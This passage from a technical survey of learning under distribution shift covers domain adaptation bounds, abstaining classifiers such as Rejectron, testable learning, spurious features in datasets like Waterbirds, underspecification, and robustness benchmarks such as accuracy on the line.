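Covariate shift holds trivially in both worlds because no number occurs in both training and deployment. This illustrates an impossibility result in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), that covariate shift and a small divergence do not guarantee success. Covariate shift and a small λ do not guarantee it either. In the snow example, a class H that contains the true rules of both worlds makes λ zero in each, but the learner has no basis for choosing between them. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, with or without covariate shift.

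Reducing the measurable terms can therefore make things worse. One popular approach reweights the training data to reduce the sum of training error and divergence. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, warns that this can increase λ without limit and that nobody would notice. Searching for features that look alike in every domain carries a similar risk.

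Stavropoulos also found a way to tighten the bound. Suppose there is no shift, but 10% of the labels are random errors that no classifier in H can predict. Then λ is 20%, and the bound for the best classifier is 30%, three times its actual error. He instead chooses a classifier h whose rate of disagreement with each f in H on deployment inputs is at most f's error rate on the training data plus ε. When f is h*, this condition limits the disagreement between h and h* on Q to R(h*, P) + ε. The error of h on Q is then at most R(h*, Q) + R(h*, P) + ε, which is λ + ε, or about 20% in the example. Checking the condition requires no labels from Q, but the bound still depends on λ, which is unknown.

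*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) derives a bound with separate terms for changes in the inputs and changes in the labelling, and gives estimators for both. By the two-worlds argument, estimating the change in labelling requires labels from deployment or some further assumption.

Even a few labelled examples from Q help. Ben-David and colleagues studied learners that minimise α times the error on labelled deployment examples plus (1 − α) times the error on training examples. This weighted error differs from the deployment error by at most (1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ). A larger α lowers this bound but makes the result depend more on the few deployment examples. The best α depends on the divergence, the two sample sizes and the complexity of H. In their sentiment classification experiments, intermediate values of α did better than using either source alone or weighting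 all examples equally.

### Abstaining on individual inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives guarantees for any training distribution P and deployment distribution Q, even if they don't overlap, by letting the classifier abstain. In this model, known as PQ learning, the learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns a classifier and the set of inputs on which to use it. The true labelling rule is assumed to belong to a known class and to be the same in training and deployment. With high probability, the classifier misclassifies at most a small share of inputs from Q and abstains on at most a small share of inputs from P.

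The limit on abstention applies to P because no useful limit could hold for every Q. If all the deployment photographs show snow, abstaining on all of them may be right. But without any limit, a classifier could meet the error target by always abstaining, and *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that the guarantee would then be vacuous. The abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same region. When this distance is large, the guarantee can hold even if the classifier abstains on most deployment inputs.

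The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search C for a rival that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. Abstain wherever h and the rival disagree, then search again, and stop when no such rival is left.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The true rule belongs to C and agrees with h on the training examples, so it is a possible rival. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, the algorithm would therefore have found a rival and continued. Abstention on P stays low because the algorithm never rejects a training example, and new draws from P resemble the old ones. In the snow example, if C contains the rules of both worlds, the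 algorithm finds a rival that differs from h on many of the snowy photographs and abstains on those.

The unlabelled deployment inputs are essential. Without them, an adversary who found one misclassified input could submit it repeatedly, and a method that judges each input separately, as most practical abstention scores do, would accept it every time. Goldwasser and colleagues also trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. A variant of Rejectron that uses no labels kept accuracy high, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

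The guarantee requires much more data than ordinary learning. Error and abstention shrink in proportion to √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of C. Without a shift, the rate is d/n. Reducing error and abstention tenfold takes about 100 times as many examples, whereas ordinary learning needs about 10 times as many. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. For d = 10 and 100,000 examples of each kind, their theorem guarantees only that error on Q is at most 20% and abstention on P at most 10%, at 95% confidence. Noise weakens the guarantee further. If even the best rule in C is wrong on a share η of inputs, errors and abstentions together can be of the order of √η, so with 1% noise they may total around 10%.

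They also advise against using the method where it would abstain mainly on one group of people. Their example is classifying gender from photographs, where commercial systems had been highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more diverse data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

Rejectron's search step is also hard to compute. It requires minimising errors on examples with arbitrary labels, which is NP-hard even for simple classes, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Kalai and Kanade replaced the minimiser with a weaker tool, a learner that tolerates noise in only one of the two labels, and proved that PQ learning is exactly as hard as learning with this kind of noise. Its difficulty appears to lie between learning from clean labels and learning from arbitrarily noisy ones. Even for conjunctions, rules such as "has fur and has a tail",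 an efficient PQ learner would solve the long-standing open problem of efficiently learning any "or" of such rules from clean examples.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Klivans and colleagues wanted guarantees that an algorithm could achieve in a reasonable time. In their model, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS), the learner receives the same data as in PQ learning but accepts or rejects the deployment sample as a whole. If it accepts, it returns a classifier whose error on Q is at most ε with high probability, whatever Q is. It must also accept, with high probability, whenever the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution.

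One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of features and of products of several features. It rejects the deployment sample if any moment is too far from its training value. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts each label from the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on training inputs are also close on deployment inputs. The guarantee extends to any labelling rule that fits tightly between an upper and a lower polynomial.

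The model places no restriction on Q, but the efficient algorithms need training inputs from a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, D, and in 1/ε. For other linear classifiers, it is D^O(log 1/ε) if the labels are clean. Convex regions can be learned without a shift in time of around 2^√D at a fixed accuracy, but every TDS learner for them needs time exponential in D. If no classifier fits both distributions, an error of order λ is unavoidable here too.

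A TDS learner may reject a sample after a harmless change, such as a few more night-time photographs, because it only has to accept when the input distributions are identical. A tolerant learner must also accept when they are close. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended tolerant learning to more classes of rules and made PQ learning much faster for several of them. For an "or" of s conjunctions with uniformly distributed yes-or-no features, the exponent in the running time fell from roughly √s to the order of log² s. The algorithm repeatedly looks for a polynomial that is large on many more deployment inputs than training inputs, and rejects the inputs where it is large.

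Their guarantee for imperfect labels is weaker when the classifier may abstain on fewer inputs. If it may abstain on a share η of P, the error bound on accepted inputs includes 1/η times the sum of the training errors of the best joint classifier and the best classifier for P alone. If both errors are 1%, this term is 20 percentage points for η = 10% and 10 points for η = 20%.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that rejecting a whole sample and rejecting individual inputs are computationally equivalent when the training distribution P can be anything, although the first looks easier. A learner that rejects a sample of m inputs has detected a difference between P and the deployment distribution Q. Replacing the training inputs in a sample with deployment inputs, one at a time, must noticeably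 lower the learner's chance of accepting at some step. That step provides a test that guesses which distribution a single input came from, with an advantage of about 1/m over chance. Combining many such tests divides the inputs into regions. The classifier abstains in regions where almost all the inputs come from Q, and uses the TDS learner's predictions in regions where that learner accepts.

The difficulty of PQ learning therefore carries over to TDS learning. Without assumptions about P, learning in this way is as hard as solving the open problem about "or" rules, even for linear classifiers with a clear gap between the classes. But the same paper shows that a learner can efficiently learn linear classifiers with abstention for any P and Q if, before receiving any deployment data, it can request labels for inputs it chooses within the support of P.

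For noisy labels, Stavropoulos used his tighter condition to redefine what a TDS learner must achieve. Under the new definition, TDS learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning from noisy labels, which researchers had not been able to show under the old one. He also showed that the number of examples required depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, a measure of how well its classifiers can fit random labels. For linear classifiers with Gaussian training inputs, he proved a lower bound of D^Ω(1/ε) on the running time of algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, such as gradient descent and moment matching. Here ε is the permitted excess error. The best known algorithms run in time of about D^(1/ε²).

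## Why classifiers learn cues that later fail

How well a classifier does on unfamiliar inputs depends on how it happens to extend its rule beyond the training data. Classifiers often extend it wrongly in a predictable way, by relying on a property that predicts the label in the training data but not in every domain. Researchers call this a spurious feature, whereas a core feature determines the label in every domain considered. In a photograph of a duck, the shape of the bill is a core feature and the pond is a spurious one.

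### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this problem. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and about 180 show a landbird on water. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

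With ordinary training, a standard image network labelled every training photograph correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 60.0%. The average is so high because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set, so the two groups with unusual backgrounds count for only 5% of the average. When Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), worst-group accuracy averaged 69.1% over three runs.

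The problem also occurs in unaltered photographs. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair on 162,770 celebrity photographs, of which 1,387 showed blond men. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

### When the cue carries real information

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) restates a model of this situation that can be worked out by hand. (Its main subject is perturbed training data, which a later section covers.) The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. The core feature z₁ follows a bell curve centred on +μ₁ or −μ₁, depending on the label. The spurious feature z₂ follows a bell curve centred on +μ₂ or −μ₂, and the sign of the centre matches the label with probability ζ. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the separability of each feature is m = μ², and a higher m means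 the two centres are easier to tell apart.

Let m₁ = 1, m₂ = 4 and ζ = 95%. The background is then easier to read than the bird, and nearly as good a guide to the label as in Waterbirds. A linear rule computes the score μ₁z₁ + τμ₂z₂ and predicts its sign, where τ sets how far the rule trusts the spurious feature. Multiplied by the true label, the score has mean m₁ + τm₂ where the two features agree, mean m₁ − τm₂ where they conflict, and variance m₁ + τ²m₂ in both cases. The accuracy is therefore

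Φ((m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A rule that trusts both features fully (τ = 1) scores Φ(5/√5) = 98.7% where they agree and Φ(−3/√5) = 9.0% where they conflict. On data like the training data this gives 0.95 × 98.7 + 0.05 × 9.0 = 94.2%. On a balanced test, where the features conflict half the time, it gives 53.9%.

| Rule | Features agree | Features conflict | Training-like data | Balanced test |
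|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts both features (τ = 1) | 98.7% | 9.0% | 94.2% | 53.9% |
| Most accurate in training (τ ≈ 0.45) | 98.1% | 27.6% | 94.6% | 62.9% |
| Core feature only (τ = 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, so it picks the first rule over the last, which does about ten points worse. The first rule would also do better on a held-out test from the same distribution. The most accurate linear rule gives the background a smaller weight, but still does much worse on the balanced test than the core feature alone. For any ζ above 50%, the best τ is above zero.

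The same holds for the cross-entropy loss that developers use in practice. If a rule uses only z₁, adding a small positive weight on z₂ lowers the average loss, because z₂ points towards the right label more often than not. The calculation uses the exact distribution, as if the training set were infinite, so the effect does not come from having too few examples.

In this model, moving to a balanced test changes P(Y | X). An input with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2 has the label +1 about 95% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the balanced test. The background was informative in training, so a classifier that ignored it would have been less accurate there.

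Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, produced this trade-off with real images by varying the strength of a colour cue. They built four datasets of buses and trucks from driving scenes, in which the share of white trucks was 75%, 80%, 85% or 90%. They trained a detector on each and tested it on data with the same colour bias and on the original test data, which they treat as unbiased. As the share of white trucks in training rose from 75% to 90%, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2% on the biased data. On the original data, mean average precision for trucks, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell by 21%.

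The two figures use different measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable, but their directions match the Gaussian model. If ζ rises from 75% to 90% and the best linear rule is refitted, accuracy rises from 86.7% to 91.7% on training-like data but falls from 81.2% to 72.2% on the balanced test. A team that measured accuracy only on training-like data would conclude that its classifier had improved.

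### A preference for simple features

The background helps in the Gaussian model because the core feature is noisy. Many image tasks are different. A clear photograph of a bird usually shows enough of the bird to identify it, so a network could in principle reach full accuracy without the background. One possible reason networks use it anyway is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules.

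Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. They built images in which a simple feature and a complex one were equally informative. Each image has a handwritten digit stacked on a small colour photograph. In all 50,000 training images, a zero comes with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to tell the two classes apart.

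Shah and colleagues tested which half of the image the networks used by replacing one half of each test image with the corresponding half of another image chosen at random. Performance fell to chance when the digits were shuffled but did not change when the photographs were, so the trained networks depended entirely on the digit. They also remained confident when the photographed vehicle contradicted the digit. In a related experiment with artificial data, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy and the complex ones could give 100%, but networks still relied only on the simple one, which shows that simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even without a distribution shift.

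A small linear model shows how this can come about during training. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the input consists of two noiseless numbers, β_c·y for the core feature and β_s·a for the spurious one, where a equals the label y with probability α. The spurious feature dominates early learning when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The two sides of the condition are proportional to how fast each weight grows at the start, if both weights begin at zero. With α = 95%, the left side is 0.9β_s, so the spurious feature's weight grows faster at first if its signal is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature's. The condition determines which feature the model learns first, but since the core feature is noiseless here, a model trained for long enough would classify every example correctly.

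Later work suggests that complete reliance on the digit is not inevitable. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the stacked images to ten classes and again found that the network relied mainly on the digits. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the original two-class task and reports that networks generally do use the photographs. Its method treats the top ranks in a spectral analysis as the most important features.

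The training algorithm also affects which cues a classifier learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights on small batches of examples, with Muon, a newer algorithm that learns features more evenly. Both were used to train classifiers to recognise digits in images with an added pixel that served as a spurious cue. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, but when the pixel was bright, gradient descent concentrated on it and Muon did better. A preference for simple features, known as simplicity bias, is harmful when the simplest feature is the spurious one, but can protect the classifier otherwise. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise found that the best amount of simplicity bias varies by task.

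### Equal test scores, different classifiers

In the stacked images, either half is enough to predict the training labels, so the learner's bias determines which half it uses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study this problem more generally in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These classifiers may behave differently after a shift, and testing on the held-out data would not reveal the difference.

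One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible and cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the data determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days equally well. With the first pair of values, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, under 5%. More early case counts would make the estimate of the growth rate more precise but wouldn't help to choose between the two forecasts.

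D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image classifiers by training 50 copies of a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 such networks would be about ten points apart. A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

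More data and a larger network did not consistently reduce the variation. Thirty versions of a larger model pretrained on a much bigger image collection scored 86.2% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. Their standard deviation was 0.8 points on pixelated images, a third of the smaller network's, but 1.9 points on images with strongly altered contrast, where the smaller network's was 0.8.

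In the same experiments, pixelation lowered the 50 networks' accuracy by about 56 points on average, and most of that loss was common to all of them. D'Amour and colleagues consider changing the seed a conservative test, because it produces only some of the classifiers that fit the data equally well. Even so, most of the drop in this case needs an explanation other than the choice of seed.

The seed can also affect how much a model relies on a particular cue. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are, then compared the versions' ratings for sentences about a man, a woman or a member of some profession. The association between professions and gender had a correlation of 0.7 with US employment statistics in some versions, but only 0.3 in others. All the versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test.

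D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the best classifier for the training distribution has to use the spurious feature. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the picture, so a classifier could gain accuracy by using them. The Gaussian model is another structural case. Retraining with several seeds helps to tell the two apart, because a structural problem should appear in every copy, while underspecification makes the copies differ. The test is incomplete because simplicity bias can lead every copy to the same cue even when the data do not require it, as happened with the digit in the stacked images.

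### A bad cue or too little data

A classifier can also fail on rare inputs, such as the snowy photographs from the old cameras, because it has had few examples to learn from. Those failures need not favour a particular wrong answer, whereas a spurious feature pushes the classifier towards one and can make its accuracy worse than guessing. The 9.0% accuracy in the Gaussian model, for example, is well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

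Both causes contribute to the errors on Waterbirds. The network that scored 60.0% in the worst group had labelled every training photograph correctly. It had fitted the few exceptions without learning a rule that carried over to new ones, as one would expect from too little data. When Sagawa and colleagues penalised large weights strongly enough that the network could no longer fit every example, its accuracy in the worst group was only 35.7% in training and 21.3% in the test.

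Waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training set, so part of this could be a bias towards predicting "landbird". But average accuracy was 95.7%, so even if all the errors had been on waterbirds with a water background, the network would have classified about 80% of those correctly. The background therefore made a large difference.

Whether more data of the same kind would help depends on which feature predicts the label better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For a rule p and N training examples, the length to be minimised is

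L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose that a rule based on the bird's shape takes 5,000 more bits to describe than one based on the background, but saves half a bit per photograph. The background gives the shorter description up to 10,000 photographs, and the shape does after that. In this situation the bad cue is a symptom of too little data, and more photographs with the same mix of backgrounds would cure it.

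The theory also predicts the opposite case. If a complicated spurious feature adds information that the core feature lacks, a learner with few examples will ignore it because its description is too long, and a learner with many will start to use it. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions with handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digits' colours were a simple spurious cue, and the images could also carry watermarks that differed between sources and were hard to learn. As the training set grew, the networks switched features in the order the theory predicted. A network can therefore rely on colour when the dataset is small, on the digit's shape when it is medium-sized, and on watermarks when it is large.

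The Gaussian model has no such range, because the background adds information at every dataset size. Bringing the best weight on the background to zero requires changing the mix of examples. The weight falls from 0.45 to zero as ζ falls from 95% to 50%.

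## Measuring accuracy under shift

A held-out test set from the training distribution cannot reveal that a classifier depends on the background of a photograph, because the background predicts the label there too. Detecting this dependence requires labelled data from a different distribution. Researchers have built many such test sets, mostly of images. The factors that each test set holds fixed determine what researchers can learn from a fall in accuracy.

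### How researchers build shifted test sets

The easiest method is to corrupt an existing test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage, such as JPEG compression, to ImageNet's test photographs. They made CIFAR-10-C in the same way, applying 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The corruption changes the pixels but not the selection of photographs, the classes or the correct labels. As long as a person could still recognise the object, this is covariate shift by design, and any fall in accuracy must come from the corruption.

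This control is useful in experiments. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) used CIFAR-10-C to examine which properties of a trained network predict the gap between its training and test accuracy. Sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly, helped predict the gap on both clean and corrupted images. Some measures that predicted little on clean images became useful on corrupted ones. However, researchers choose the corruptions, which may not resemble the changes a classifier encounters in use. Models trained on web-scale data, which a later section covers, have also made ImageNet-C less demanding.

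Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a second test set for ImageNet, from new, unmodified photographs, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. The classes are the same, and the shift comes from whatever the procedure left unspecified. The new test was not meant to be harder, but *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that all 78 of its ordinary ImageNet classifiers scored lower on it. The trend among these classifiers predicted a drop of 8.6 percentage points for one as accurate as EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a large network trained on 300 million extra images, but that network dropped 7.5 points. People are about equally accurate on the two test sets, so bad labels are an unlikely explanation for the lower scores.

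The remaining method is to hold out whole domains, as Beery and her co-authors did with camera sites. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets with three to six domains each. One of them, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes, such as "dog" and "guitar". Researchers train on three of these styles and test on the fourth. Another uses photographs from four of the camera sites in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*.

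WILDS, a collection by Koh and colleagues, has ten datasets from practical applications. In one, a classifier learns to find tumours on tissue slides from some hospitals and is scored on slides from a different hospital. In a satellite dataset, the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. The score is accuracy in the region of the world where the classifier is least accurate.

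Only the task and the list of classes are sure to stay the same between the training domains and a held-out domain. Two hospitals, for example, may differ in their inputs, class frequencies and labelling. These differences make held-out domains more realistic than tests on corrupted images, but a fall in accuracy has no single obvious cause. DomainBed's small number of domains is another weakness, because a score on sketches covers only one new style.

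Keeping the held-out domain unseen is also hard. Every training method has settings to choose, and choosing those that score best on the test domain uses labels that were supposed to be unavailable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings, and DomainBed includes three such rules. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises a similar concern about networks that start from pretrained weights, which may already carry information about the test domain. In PACS, for example, photographs are hardly a new style for a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains a great many of them.

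Later test sets cover more kinds of shift. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), NICO++, a collection of 200,000 images, showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. The paper's own benchmark tests classifiers that combine several kinds of input, including cases where an input is corrupted or missing.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how well a classifier's accuracy before a shift predicts its accuracy after it. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For each training distribution, they plotted the models' accuracy under shift against their in-distribution (ID) accuracy. On many datasets the points lay close to a straight line.

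The line is straightest after a change of scale called the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the number below which a standard normal variable falls with probability a. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors. The fitted line is

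Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = slope · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset.

With a slope of 0.7 and no offset, a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy would score 81.5% under shift, one with 95% would score 87.5%, and one with 99% would score 94.8%. All three models lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

The table gives R² for some of the shifts, which is the share of the variation in transformed accuracy that the line accounts for.

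| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, collected by the same recipe | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| New camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| New camera traps, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

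Miller and colleagues found that training for longer, changing the network's size or using as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set moved models along the line relating accuracy on CIFAR-10 to accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, but not off it. Accuracy was clearly lower after the shift, but could be predicted almost perfectly from accuracy before it. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not explain this predictability, because it only limits how far the error can rise and allows any pattern within that limit.

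Among the 50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues, ordinary accuracy barely predicted accuracy on corrupted images. This result is compatible with such a line, because the networks' ordinary accuracies were nearly identical, and a trend that is obvious among models between 60% and 90% can disappear within such a narrow range. The line is therefore a poor guide for choosing between models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy.

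### Why a line might appear, and when it does not

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the line can be derived. The label y is +1 or −1, and the d features of an input follow bell curves with standard deviation σ around the centre yμ. After the shift, αμ + βΔ replaces μ and γσ replaces σ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, with θ also scaled to length 1. Its ID accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), and substituting the new centre and standard deviation gives

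Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · θ·Δ.

The last term is the only one that could scatter the classifiers around the line. But in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so θ·Δ is usually of order 1/√d. With 100,000 features, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, the last term is below 0.005 with probability at least 95%.

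The derivation requires a shift that is unrelated to what the classifier learned. Changing the backgrounds in Waterbirds does not meet this requirement, because it alters a feature that many classifiers use. In the Gaussian model of the bird and its background, the rule that used both features had higher ID accuracy than the rule based on the bird alone, but lower accuracy on the balanced test.

The pattern also does not hold for some real shifts. Among models with 95% ID accuracy on the tissue slides, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this variation, but strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced it. The trend was also less regular on another version of the camera-trap dataset, which split the training and ID test data differently.

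Gaussian noise was another exception, with an R² of 0.44 on CIFAR-10. The theory suggests this is because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together, whereas ordinary noise changes each pixel independently and so alters the pattern of variation as well as its size. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same covariance as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

Pretraining can move models to a different line, as it did on the camera traps but not on the satellite images. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without further training also formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets. Because these models weren't trained on CIFAR-10, this suggests that part of the usual drop comes from learning patterns specific to the training distribution. Their accuracy still fell on the new set, so part of the drop probably comes from the new images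 being harder for these models.

### Effective robustness

If most models lie on one line, a better score under shift may only mean that a model is better in general. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract the score that the line predicts. Let β(a) be the predicted accuracy under shift for a model with ID accuracy a. (This β is unrelated to the one in the derivation above.) The effective robustness of a model f is

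ρ(f) = (accuracy of f under shift) − β(ID accuracy of f).

On the line with slope 0.7, β(90%) is 81.5%, so a model that scores 90% before the shift and 84% after it has an effective robustness of 2.5 percentage points. A model that scores 95% and 87.5% has an effective robustness of zero, although it is more accurate on both distributions. The measure is meant to judge whether a training method adds something beyond general accuracy, not to choose which model to use.

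Effective robustness can rise even when a change makes a model less accurate both before and after the shift. Suppose a model for a task with two equally common classes scores 99% before the shift and 94.8% after it, exactly on the line, and its developers make it answer at random half the time. Its scores fall to 74.5% and 72.4%. The line predicts only 67.8% under shift for a model with 74.5% ID accuracy, so effective robustness rises from zero to 4.6 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a method brings to a given model, which is −22.4 points in this example.

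"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The models include 78 with ordinary training, 86 with a technique intended to increase robustness, such as adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data. Seven of the test sets contain natural shifts in unmodified images. These include ImageNetV2, sets of video frames, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. The other conditions are synthetic, with 38 types of corruption as well as changes of artistic style and adversarial attacks. Only 113 of ObjectNet's classes overlap with ImageNet's, so in-distribution accuracy for that comparison is measured on the same 113 classes. Otherwise, the effect of different classes could be mistaken for an effect of the shift.

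A good score on corrupted images, such as those in ImageNet-C, is weak evidence that a model will do well on new photographs. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. No single synthetic test consistently predicted the results on natural shifts, although brightness changes and blur did better than most.

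ImageNet-A, one of the natural test sets, shows how selecting test images by difficulty can distort the trend between accuracy on two test sets. It consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The trend bends at the ResNet-50's accuracy because that network was used to select the photographs.

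### Subsets where better classifiers do worse

Many researchers took accuracy on the line as a sign that spurious features do little harm in practice. If models gained ID accuracy by using features that fail elsewhere, those with higher ID accuracy should do worse under shift. Teney and colleagues questioned this view in 2023. They tested a more varied selection of models and found real datasets on which ID accuracy and accuracy under shift were inversely correlated.

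Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for the same reversal within test sets where overall accuracy rises with ID accuracy. In an invented example, three models have ID accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%. At a new camera site they correctly classify 42, 49 and 56 of 70 daylight photographs, but only 15, 12 and 9 of 30 infrared ones. Their totals are 57, 61 and 65 out of 100, so overall accuracy at the site rises with ID accuracy while accuracy on infrared photographs falls.

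In real data, nobody knows beforehand which photographs to separate. The selection method, OODSelect, looks for them as follows:

1. Train many models on the same data and measure each one's ID accuracy on a held-out test, using the probit scale.
2. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each image from the shifted test set, and enter 1 where the model is right and 0 where it is wrong.
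3. For any choice of S images, average the chosen columns to get each model's accuracy on them, then compute the correlation with ID accuracy across models.
4. Search for the S images that make this correlation as low as possible.

Trying every subset is out of the question, so the method gives each image a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

correlation + λ · (S − Σsⱼ)².

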